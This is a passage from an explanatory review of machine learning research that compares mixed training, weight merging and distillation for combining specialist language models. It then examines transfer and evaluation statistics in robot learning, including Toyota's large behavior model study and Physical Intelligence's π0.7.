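where x_i is a problem, y_i,<t is the student's answer before position t, p_θ gives the student's probabilities, p_k(i) gives those of the selected specialist, and N is the total number of answer tokens in the batch. D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

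D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum covers every possible next token v. If only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the teacher gives each 0.5, the result is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be 0 if the student and teacher gave the same probabilities.

Here the student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for an answer thousands of tokens long. The student also learns from its own answers, including its mistakes, while Gato learned from recordings of other agents.

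Developers can combine merging and distillation. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took five specialists built from a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and merged them with equal weight. The merged model averaged 67.6 across five domains, against 58.1 for the original model. After 50 updates of distillation on its own answers, it reached 69.8, close to the 70.9 from using the best specialist in each domain. The same 50 updates brought the original model to only 66.5. Distilling the merged model on answers the teachers had written in advance gave 68.6, about 1.2 points lower than distilling on its own answers.

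### A direct comparison

*To Mix or To Merge* compared training skills together with merging specialists on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model was first fine-tuned on 14 million example answers. Five copies were then trained by reinforcement learning for 400 steps each, to specialise in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Another copy was trained on all five datasets together for 1,000 steps. The table gives the results for mathematics and tool use, with averages over all nine tests in the study.

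| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Specialists combined by distillation | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

Mixed training took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the 17,230 needed to train the five specialists (15,779) and distill them (1,452). The best weight merge averaged 61.0 without distillation, but it still required all five specialists.

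The saving came from training for 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. The specialists may simply have trained for longer than necessary, so the researchers also merged specialists trained for only 200 steps each. These averaged 57.0, about 4 points below the mixed model. The comparison slightly favours mixed training, because at the study's rates the five short runs would take about 7,900 GPU hours before merging. Even so, it suggests that the mixed model learned something useful for each domain from the others.

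The specialists' scores also show transfer between skills. Training on instruction following alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the mathematics specialist scored 58.5 and the science specialist 53.8. The researchers suggest that the test depends more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge.

On tool use, by contrast, the specialists in the other four domains scored between 49.6 and 50.6, about the same as before their training. Their training answers contained no tool calls or exchanges with an environment, so reinforcement learning had no good or bad calls to reward. This matches the eleventh feature in the theory of transfer, which the other domains couldn't supply because they never used it. Yet the mixed model, which did train on tool use, beat the tool-use specialist. Merging that specialist with the mathematics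 specialist also raised its score from 59.1 to 61.5, and merging it with the coding specialist raised it to 62.3. Tool-use data probably teaches the model how to make a call and read the result, while training in other domains helps it decide which call to make.

The mixed model did worse than the specialists on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On a coding test, it scored 56.6, compared with 58.9 for the coding specialist. It solved one AIME 2025 problem in 55% of attempts, compared with 5% for the mathematics specialist, but it solved another in 58%, compared with the specialist's 81%.

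The mixed model also became worse at checking reasoning. Each model judged its own solutions from the reasoning, without the final answer. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 82.3 after merging weights, 81.0 after distillation and only 58.1 after mixed training. The test used only one prompt wording, so the size of the drop may depend on that wording. But a developer who wants a model to catch its own errors would have reason to prefer combined specialists, even at a higher cost.

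### Studies that found interference

The largest loss of an earlier skill occurred when a model learned its domains one after another. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 57.7 at the end. A short extra round of mathematics training brought it back to 66.0 and changed the other scores by less than a point, so the model had kept most of what it had learned.

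Ding and colleagues also trained a model on all four domains together. It scored 64.8 in mathematics and 48.6 in code, while the specialists scored 66.8 and 52.7. Joint training therefore did some harm, though it harmed mathematics far less than training in sequence did. The same experiments also found a large benefit from training on code alone, which raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6.

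In some parts of the network, the gradients for mathematics and question answering clearly opposed each other, although over the whole network they were almost at right angles, which would suggest little conflict. When the researchers undid the question-answering stage's changes in about a tenth of the network, they recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost in that stage. These results come from single training runs, so the small differences between methods could be due to chance.

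Distillation can also cause interference. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, used specialists with 1.7 billion parameters to teach a model with 8 billion. A small specialist has weaknesses that a larger student shouldn't copy, so their method passes on only the change that reinforcement learning made to the specialist. For each token a, the signal is

Δ(a) = log π⁺(a) − log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the small model gave the token before reinforcement learning and π⁺(a) is the probability afterwards. If training raised it from 0.2 to 0.4, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the larger model's own probability was.

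Fu and colleagues compared teaching the larger model all three skills together with training a separate student for each. Training them together raised the mathematics score from 36.6 to 37.8 and the code score from 39.2 to 41.0, but lowered the instruction-following score from 45.1 to 38.8. With ordinary distillation, instruction following fell further, from 47.7 to 36.2. The researchers think conflicting training signals from the specialists may be responsible. The mathematics and code specialists agreed on about 94% of tokens, while the instruction-following specialist agreed with either of them on only about 78%. This pattern suggests their explanation may be right but doesn't test it, since it comes from only three specialists.

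Gao and colleagues tested whether disagreement between teachers was the main problem, and found little sign that it was. They distilled specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following into a student model with 3 billion parameters. The teachers strongly disagreed on only 0.62% of tokens, and removing the most disputed tokens from training made the student worse.

They found a simpler problem in the distillation objective, which counts every token equally. Mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following answers averaged 409, so instruction following supplied only 0.99% of the tokens despite making up 20.3% of the problems. Giving each domain an equal share of the loss multiplied the weight of each instruction-following token by about 33. This raised the instruction-following score from 43.6 to 47.5 and hardly changed the mathematics and code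 scores.

Gao and colleagues then shifted training towards whichever domain was furthest from its teacher, and updated the student's probabilities more often when calculating the loss. To compare methods, they measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each one recovered:

| Method | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 35.6% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 49.3% |
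| Task arithmetic | 71.7% |
| Distillation with all three changes | 83.4% |

Here, unlike in *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed training was clearly worse than a good way of combining specialists, though better than a bad one. The drops in instruction following in *Proxy OPD* and the low score for ordinary distillation in this table both occurred while researchers were combining specialists. Training specialists separately therefore doesn't avoid interference, because the skills still have to fit into one network at the end.

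### Why the studies disagree

Model size can't explain much of the disagreement. *To Mix or To Merge* and the study by Ding and colleagues both used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, yet mixed training beat the mathematics specialist in the first and fell short of it in the second. Size may matter over a wider range than these studies cover.

The biggest loss of mathematics skill occurred when training moved from mathematics to other subjects, so training order explains it. But order can't explain why instruction following got worse in *Proxy OPD*, which alternated between the three domains throughout training.

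The choice of domains explains more. Mathematics, code and science often helped one another, probably because all three benefit from long, careful reasoning. Most of the large losses involved a different kind of skill, such as instruction following or creative writing. But this pattern isn't reliable: in *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed training improved instruction following, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the mixed model also did worse than the specialists in mathematics and code.

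The type of reward may be part of the reason. The mixed training in *To Mix or To Merge* used answers that a program could check, while Ding and colleagues used another AI model to score creative writing. However, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found interference in *RM-OPD* even with right-or-wrong rewards. They trained reward models, which judge which of two answers is better, on mathematics, code and safety. Mixed training didn't match the specialists, and distilling the specialists into one model gave average scores 4.6% to 5.55% higher than mixed training. Training on mathematics also lowered accuracy on safety judgements from 71.9% to 68.9%. Each judgement earned a single reward for its verdict, so the reward didn't distinguish good steps in the reasoning from bad ones.

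The balance of training and the starting model seem to matter at least as much. By balancing training, Gao and colleagues more than doubled the improvement that distillation recovered, with the same domains, specialists and student size. When Chang and colleagues applied the same methods to their merged model, its average score was 68.5, compared with 69.0 without them. Their student was already close to its teachers, so there was less imbalance to correct. A good starting point might also explain why ordinary distillation worked well in *To Mix or To Merge*, where the student had already learned from 14 million examples. No study has varied the starting model, domains and rewards together, so this remains a guess.

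### What small open models can show

Small models make controlled experiments possible. Gao and colleagues chose a 3-billion-parameter model partly so that they could repeat the whole process on one machine with eight GPUs, changing one part at a time. Some of what they found should hold at any size. For example, if one domain's answers are 25 times as long as another's, a loss that counts every token equally will favour the longer answers in a large model too.

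The amount of interference is much less likely to carry over to frontier models. They have far more capacity, which should reduce interference. But they also learn many more skills than the three to five in these studies, including tasks that take hours of work with tools, which may increase interference. A test on a 4-billion-parameter model can't show which effect is larger.

Leading developers' choices are only weak evidence about which method gives better scores. DeepSeek used mixed training for R1 and more than ten specialist teachers for V4, but many other things changed between those models. Combining specialists also lets separate teams work in parallel, and lets a developer retrain one specialist without repeating the reinforcement learning for all the others. *To Mix or To Merge* found that distillation had only a small advantage over simple weight merging, and suggests that developers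 may favour it because it is flexible. A company could reasonably accept the extra computation for these reasons even if mixed training produced an equally good model.

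## Do robots learn a task better after training on others?

A robot usually learns a new task from fewer demonstrations if its model has already trained on many other tasks. In the most careful study so far, the Toyota Research Institute fine-tuned a pretrained model for one simulated task at a time and found that it needed less than 30% as much data as models trained from scratch. A model that does every task with one set of weights has usually done somewhat worse than models specialized for each task, but most robot experiments are too small to measure the difference well.

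### Scarce data and different bodies

Nobody has a stock of recorded robot movements comparable to the text that language models learn from. Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Laboratories can pool their recordings, but their robots have different bodies.

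In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They reduced each action to seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The numbers could still mean positions on one robot and speeds on another, so the same seven could produce very different movements. The network could identify the robot it was controlling only from camera images and a written instruction.

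Even so, pooling data seemed to help. Google DeepMind's *Scaling up learning across many different robot types* reports that RT-1-X, a model trained on the pooled data, improved success rates by an average of 50% across five common robots, compared with methods developed for each robot. According to the *Open X-Embodiment* website, each of those methods was the dataset creators' own model, trained only on their own data. Because the architecture differed as well as the data, some of the gain may have come from a better network.

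### Toyota's controlled comparison

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which the Toyota Research Institute released in July 2025, kept the architecture the same. A version by Barreiros, Beaulieu and Bhat and others later appeared in *Science Robotics*. The model controls two robot arms at a table, and it produces movements by diffusion, which means turning random noise into a movement step by step. In training, the system adds noise ε to a recorded movement A, and the network learns to estimate that noise:

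L(θ) = ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖²

Here O stands for the observations (camera images, arm positions and a written instruction) and k for the noise level. To generate a movement, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Each movement covers 1.6 seconds, and the robot carries out the first half before the model generates the next one.

The researchers pretrained this model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 hours, covering 532 tasks, were their own, and the rest came from Open X-Embodiment. For each test task, they compared a network trained from scratch on that task, the pretrained model without fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned on the task. Unlike the pretrained model, the fine-tuned copy is a specialist, so its results show whether general training makes a task easier to learn.

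They ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, or about 200 times in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. On the real robots, an operator set up a starting arrangement, ran every policy from it in random order, and restored the scene each time by matching it to a reference image. The operator didn't know which policy was running.

The table counts results on 16 simulated tasks that were part of pretraining. "Better" and "worse" mean that the difference from the single-task network was statistically significant. In the shifted conditions, the researchers changed things such as lighting, colours and camera positions.

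| Model | Conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Normal | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | Shifted | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Not fine-tuned | Normal | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Not fine-tuned | Shifted | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Pretraining helped most when conditions differed from those in the task's own demonstrations. The pretraining data covered hundreds of tasks and many laboratories, so it varied much more than the data for a single task. This matters because a robot at work will rarely face exactly the conditions it trained in.

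Without fine-tuning, the general model did about as well as the single-task networks in simulation and worse on real robots in normal conditions. It put a kiwi in the centre of the table in 20% of real runs, compared with 44% for the single-task network and 82% for the fine-tuned model. It often did the wrong task, such as moving a different object. The researchers blame this partly on the small network that processes the instructions. Large general-purpose AI models handle instructions much better, and *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen, 2026) found that such models could beat trained robot policies by commanding the arms directly, without any task data.

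In normal conditions, the fine-tuned model clearly failed at only one task, turning a cup upside down. It succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the single-task network, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. Many simulated demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved, and the model had learned to pause too. Removing the pauses from the pretraining data made the robot start promptly, but the pretrained model then did the wrong task more often. The researchers suspect that the pauses taught it to use the instruction, because the scene at the start of a run gives little indication of what to do.

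### New tasks and the saving in data

The researchers also tested tasks left out of pretraining. Five were long jobs on real robots, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, or coring and slicing an apple, then wiping the knife. Five more took place in a simulated kitchen that the model had never seen. Complete success was rare on some tasks, so the researchers also measured the share of intermediate steps each policy completed. By that measure, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on four of the five real tasks and four of the five simulated ones. On complete successes, it was clearly better on two real tasks and three simulated ones.

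To measure how much less data the model needed, they fine-tuned it on only part of each task's demonstrations. On the five simulated tasks, it matched the single-task networks with less than 30% of the data. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, the model fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations (about 34) beat a single-task network trained on all of them.

This is stronger evidence for general training than Gato's block-stacking result, because the researchers varied the amount of pretraining. They pretrained on a quarter, half or all of their own tasks, or on all of them plus data from other laboratories. When they fine-tuned on 15% of the new tasks' demonstrations, each larger pretraining set gave a clear improvement. Recordings of other laboratories' robots therefore helped even on Toyota's robots. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of task variety from that of data quantity,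 since both grew together. Even 1,700 hours covers only a little of what a robot might meet, and in a later Toyota study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues still describe insufficient coverage as the limit on how well these models generalise.

### The normalisation error

After finishing the tests, the Toyota researchers found a mistake in their pretraining code. Robots differ in how far they typically move, so the system rescales each movement x to a common range:

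y = 2(x − q₂) / (q₉₈ − q₂) − 1

Here q₂ and q₉₈ are the values that 2% and 98% of the movements in that data source fall below, and the system limits y to between −1.5 and 1.5. Suppose these values are −2 cm and 2 cm for one robot. A movement of 1 cm then becomes 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 0.5. With another robot's values of −5 cm and 5 cm, the same movement would become 2 × 6/10 − 1 = 0.2. The code had sometimes used values from the wrong source, so the model had trained on some movements at the wrong scale.

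Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so the researchers retrained the model correctly and tested it, without fine-tuning, on the 16 familiar simulated tasks. The correction made little difference in normal conditions, but in shifted conditions the corrected model was clearly better on four tasks and better overall. The main results therefore probably understate what the general model could do, at least without fine-tuning. The researchers also warn that choices such as how to normalise the data often affect performance more than changes to the architecture do, so it is easy to credit the wrong one when a comparison changes both.

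### One general model against specialists

Two studies from 2026 compared one general model with specialist models. Both used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

*Being-H0.5* (2026), from the research group BeingBeyond, describes a model pretrained on 35,000 hours of data, including 16,000 hours of video of people using their hands. It gives each type of joint a fixed place in the list of numbers that describes an action, so a right arm uses the same places on every robot. One general model was only slightly behind specialists on two sets of simulated household tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, and in most categories of blind tests on five real robots. When neither had the pretraining, the general model did much worse than the specialists, so a single model for several robots seems to need broad pretraining even more than a specialist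 does.

In March 2026, Zhang, Luo and colleagues started from the same model and found a much larger loss (*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*). They tested 12 tasks on three real robots, with 20 trials of each task.

| Test | Specialists | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| *Being-H0.5*, LIBERO | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| *Being-H0.5*, RoboCasa | 53.9% | 53.3% |
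| Zhang and colleagues, real robots, ordinary training | 60.8% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, real robots, reweighted training | 67.1% | 63.8% |

The reweighting gives more influence to recorded actions with recognisable consequences. After each action, a small scoring network tries to pick out what the camera really saw next from a pool of N candidates, most of them from other recordings. If it gives the true outcome a probability p, that example's weight in training is

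w = exp(T/β), where T = log(pN)

with w limited to between 0.25 and 4. With 100 candidates, a guess at random would give the true outcome a probability of 0.01. If the scorer gives it 0.05, then T = log 5, or about 1.61, and with β at 1.5 the example gets a weight of about 2.9. If the scorer gives it 0.002, the weight falls to about 0.34. Hesitant or clumsy demonstrations, and those from a robot too different to be useful, should tend to get low weights.

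Part of the loss under ordinary training may come from how Zhang and colleagues allocated training steps. They gave every method 60,000 steps, so the general model had to divide them among five sources of data, while each specialist could use them all on one. In the simulated tests of *Being-H0.5*, the general model had twice as many steps as each specialist, to cover twice as many benchmarks.

The specialists in these two studies were also broad, each covering a whole robot or a whole benchmark, and RoboCasa alone has 24 tasks. The small gaps show that one model can serve several robots, but not that it would match a network trained on a single task. Narrower specialists have outperformed general models by varying amounts. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), ten specialists, each trained to handle one object with a robot hand, beat a single general policy by 26 points. That comparison is unfair to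 the general policy, which had only the sensors a real robot would have, while the specialists had exact information from the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found only a slight advantage for single-task experts after further training. With one method, improving a policy on 16 tasks in separate runs took 2.9 times as many training steps as improving it on all of them together, for similar gains.

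### When a task has plenty of its own data

Pretraining may help less as a robot gets more demonstrations of the task itself. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested this on an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The ACT policy learned the task from scratch, while π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA are pretrained vision-language-action models that Cowling fine-tuned. The table gives successes in 40 attempts.

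| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 | 14 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 | 15 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 scored far higher than ACT. ACT scored higher with 100 or more, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar crossover in language models, where a model trained from scratch on one language eventually overtook a fine-tuned multilingual one.

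But the way Cowling trained the models may have caused the plateau in π0.5's results. Cowling trained every π0.5 model for the same number of steps, so the one given 200 demonstrations saw each recorded frame only about twice, while ACT saw each frame about eight times. Cowling also tested π0.5 in dimmer light. The two networks also differ in design as well as pretraining, a problem that Toyota's comparison avoided. In Toyota's tests, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead even with all the demonstrations, nearly 500 of them for slicing the apple. Perhaps a model can learn to move a ball from scratch with 100 demonstrations but needs more than several hundred to learn a long task with a knife.

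SmolVLA's scores show that pretraining doesn't guarantee a good result. Its arm never started moving in 94 of 200 attempts, probably because of pauses at the start of the demonstrations, as in Toyota's simulated tasks. The method of fine-tuning also made a large difference. When Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of π0.5's weights, a common way to save memory, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. The scores in the table come from training a much larger part of the network, which gave 130 successes in 200 attempts.

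### How much a few trials can show

If two policies each have a true success rate of p and each gets n trials, chance alone will usually keep the difference between their measured rates within about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where "usually" means 95% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, this is 44 percentage points for 10 trials of each policy, 31 points for 20, 20 points for 50 and 10 points for 200. Getting it down to 5 points would take about 770 trials of each policy. A run of the apple task can last three minutes, so that could mean 38 hours of robot time per policy, plus the time to reset the scene and buy more apples.

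Combining tasks helps, but not always enough. Zhang and colleagues ran 240 real trials per method. By the same kind of calculation, the general model's 10.8-point loss under ordinary training could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, so there probably was a loss. With reweighting, the 3.3-point loss is compatible with anything from a 12-point loss to a 5-point gain. They cite a group of long tasks as a sign of useful transfer between robots because the reweighted general model beat the ordinary specialists on them, 65.0% to 63.3%, but with 60 trials per policy, that difference is a single success.

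Cowling measured this noise by testing the same trained models twice. The two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, and a third of the ball placements changed from success to failure or the reverse. Two models tested ten times each would have to differ by about six successes before chance became an unlikely explanation. Small trials also tend to exaggerate published gains, because a team that tries several methods is likely to report one that was lucky. The Toyota researchers see a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

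*X2Real* (2026) recommends simulation as a complement to real tests because it makes large samples practical, while the scale of real tests depends on how many robots a laboratory has. But simulated results can contradict real ones. On Toyota's kiwi task, the fine-tuned model did worse than the single-task network in simulation (9% against 13.5%) but far better on the real robot.

Blind testing matters because the person running a trial places the objects, decides when to give up on a stuck robot, and judges the result. In Toyota's real-world tests, the single-task network turned a mug the right way up in 84% of runs when operators chose the stopping point. Applying the simulator's time limit to the same recordings cut this to 46%. An operator who knew which policy was running and wanted it to win could raise its score considerably by giving it more time.

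Cowling scored the trials without blinding and later checked the scores against recordings of the arm's movements and the camera images. The scores didn't match the recordings in 27 of 1,340 trials, far too few to explain a result like 16 successes against 1. This check can catch wrongly recorded successes, but it can't show whether the operator placed the balls slightly more helpfully for one model.

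More trials of the same model also can't show how much its success rate depends on luck in training. Cowling trained another policy twice on the same 100 demonstrations, changing only the random seed, and one version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts while the other succeeded in none of 20. Toyota's statistics don't account for this variation, because training and testing enough copies of each model would have been very expensive.

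## Can a robot model do a task it has never been shown?

Some robot models can now do short new tasks without any training data for them, and can do a familiar task on a robot that has never done it. They succeed less often at these than at tasks from their training, and longer new tasks still need a person or another model to give instructions one step at a time. In Toyota's study, broad training let a robot learn a new task from less data. The most detailed evidence on doing new tasks with no data for them comes from π0.7, a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026.

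### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Developers then train it further on robot recordings. The model starts this training with knowledge that robot data could hardly supply, such as what a toaster looks like or which object a person would use to eat soup.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters in two parts. The larger part, the backbone, is Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It processes the prompt, the positions of the robot's joints and the images from up to four cameras, including frames from the last few seconds. The smaller part, the action expert, has 860 million parameters and uses the backbone's internal results to generate movements.

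The action expert produces 50 movement commands at once, whereas Gato generated its actions one token at a time. The 50 commands are one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newly generated set. In its simplest configuration, the model generates all 50 in 38 milliseconds on one GPU.

### Flow matching

Suppose some people reach around the left side of a cup and others around the right. A network trained to minimise its average error will output the path halfway between them and knock the cup over. Flow matching avoids this by gradually turning random noise into one of the plausible movements.

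In training, the system takes a recorded movement a, some random noise ε and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

a_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ a

The mixture is pure noise when τ is 0 and the recorded movement when τ is 1. Getting from one to the other requires a total change of a − ε, and the network v_θ learns to estimate that change from the mixture:

L(θ) = ‖v_θ(a_τ, τ, o, C) − (a − ε)‖²

Here o stands for the observations and C for the prompt. To generate a movement, π0.7 starts from noise and adds a fifth of the network's current estimate, five times over. (Toyota's diffusion model is a close relative that estimates the noise instead.)

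An example with a single number shows how this picks a side. Let +3 mean passing the cup on the right and −3 on the left, with both equally common in the data, and let the noise follow a standard normal distribution. If the starting noise is 1, a perfectly trained network moves it to 0.8, then 1.08, 1.72, 2.36 and finally 3. The first step goes towards the average, 0, because pure noise carries no information about which side to choose. The result is still positive, and from then on a positive value is more likely to have come from a recording that went right, so the later steps move towards 3. Starting from −1, the same network ends at −3.

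### Learning from bad recordings

Flow matching reproduces the range of movements in the data, including the clumsy ones. The usual remedy is to throw bad recordings away, as Gato's designers did in some environments. Ai and colleagues kept them, along with failures and recordings of earlier models at work, and described each one in the prompt. Besides the overall task, a full prompt contains:

- the current subtask, such as picking up the peeler
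- goal images of what the cameras should see shortly
- the speed, given as the length of the recording to the nearest 500 time steps
- a quality score from 1 to 5
- a label for whether the robot is making a mistake at this point
- the type of command the robot expects

People assigned the quality scores and marked the mistakes.

To see why the labels help, suppose only a quarter of the shirt-folding recordings are good. In the good ones, the gripper takes the shirt by its corner 80% of the time, and in the rest, 40% of the time. A model trained without labels learns the overall rate, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 50%. With labels, it learns the two rates separately, so a prompt that specifies high quality produces the corner grasp 80% of the time. The poor recordings are still useful because they also show how fabric moves and what to do after a bad grasp. When the company runs π0.7, it always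 sets quality to 5 and mistakes to false, and it sets the speed so that the requested length is shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained eight new models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with and without the labels. The models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer data could make the model worse.

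A new task has no recordings with quality scores, so the scores can help there only if the model has learned what good work looks like across many tasks.

The goal images come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model adapted from an image generator. It generates what each camera should see once the current subtask is done, and updates the images every four seconds or whenever the subtask changes. Because it was trained on images and video from the web, it can produce sensible images for situations that the robot recordings don't cover. Only a quarter of π0.7's training examples included goal images, and other parts of the prompt were randomly left out, so π0.7 also works without them.

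### Matching specialists

Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. With no further training for these jobs, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists, and it built more boxes and folded more items of varied laundry per hour. It also did nearly as well as specialists that the company had fine-tuned on demonstrations of other jobs, such as making a peanut butter sandwich or replacing a bin bag.

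This is a better result for a general model than most robot studies have found, but part of π0.7's skill came from distillation. Its training data included recordings produced by the reinforcement-learning specialists, so someone had to train those specialists first. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without any recordings of models at work, it did worse on every task in that comparison. The specialists were also built on an older model, π0.6, so some of π0.7's advantage may come from its newer design. A stricter comparison, like the one in Toyota's study, would fine-tune a separate copy of π0.7 for each task.

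### A familiar task on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues collected most of their laundry data on a small, light robot with two arms. They then tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The training data included the UR5e pair doing other tasks but not laundry, so the combination of robot and task was new.

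The model had to move differently from the recordings. On the small robot, people tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e the model grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms better. In another test, the model had learned to put shirts in a bag using data from a robot that held the bag open with one arm. It then did the job on a one-armed UR5e by lifting the shirts in from above.

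For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts by remote control on the same UR5e pair. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded shirts on this pair, and they got no warm-up.

| | Full success | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ten expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 with generated goal images | 80% | 85.6% |

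The operators had only three attempts each, 30 in all. If the model also had 30, chance could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points even if the model and the operators were equally good, so the near-tie in full success is partly luck. The operators would also presumably improve with practice. Still, the model completed most of the folds without ever having folded anything with these arms, which is strong evidence of zero-shot transfer between robot bodies. With such transfer, a company could collect demonstrations on cheap, light robots and use them on industrial arms that are hard to steer by hand.

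Moving a task to a new robot is harder when the two robots differ more. When Ai and colleagues moved simpler tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, from the UR5e pair to the small robot, π0.6 still did well but the older π0.5 did very badly. On the harder move to a single UR5e arm, π0.7 was clearly better than both. Google DeepMind (2025) had already reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer motions from one robot to another without a specialised version for each robot.

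Other studies have found less transfer. In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that training on many robots has often worked little better than training on the target robot alone. They suspected that models fail to connect recordings that look different but show the same behaviour. So they trained a model to predict both the robot's movements and something that changes little between robots, such as the gripper's path across the camera image.

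Researchers pretrained a model on simulated kitchen tasks with three robots, then gave it 50 demonstrations of each task on a new robot. Training it to also predict gripper paths helped more than training it to predict the positions of objects or describe the movement in words. On most tasks, the extra predictions improved results by 5% when the model had no data from other robots and by 19% when it had the most. If the model knew the gripper from pretraining, data from other robots was often as useful as data from the target robot, but it took more than three times as many demonstrations. With an unfamiliar gripper, data from other robots was much less useful. The model learned faster but still needed demonstrations on the new robot. Even so, the findings suggest that some of the mixed results with data from other robots come from how models use it.

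### New tasks, short and long

A robot can't do a new task if it ignores the instruction, as Toyota's model often did. Ai and colleagues checked π0.7 for this by telling it to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the opposite of what the robots always did in the training data. It did much better than the older models. It also moved food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving it from fridge to microwave, but it needed the goal images to do this.

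The researchers then tried short tasks for which they had collected no data, such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee maker, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. π0.7 could do these from the instruction alone, and adding goal images made little difference.

Just asking π0.7 to do a long new task didn't work. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer or toasting a bagel can take up to five minutes and involves several stages. A person had to coach the robot through these tasks with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With coaching, π0.7 did far better than the older models, which often failed to follow the instructions at all.

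In coaching, a person does the planning and the robot carries out a series of short tasks, some of them new. The result adds to the evidence on short tasks but doesn't show that the model can work out a long one. Ai and colleagues then automated the planning by training a second model on the record of a person's instructions and using it to give π0.7 its instructions. On five tasks, this worked about as well as live coaching. By then the system had training data for the task, though the data consisted of spoken steps rather than movements. The automated version is therefore an example of faster learning, from data that is much easier to collect than demonstrations by remote control.

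According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training. On new tasks, and on familiar tasks with a new robot, the rate is between 60% and 80%. At that rate, a robot would need supervision in most kitchens.

### How new the new tasks were

Ai and colleagues warn that there is so much training data that it is hard to tell which tasks the model has never seen. They didn't deliberately collect any recordings of the air-fryer task, for example, but similar appliances appear in the videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories. A relevant movement could also appear under a different label or in the background of another task. They did exclude recordings of earlier models attempting the new-task tests, which were the most obvious way for those tasks to get into the training data.

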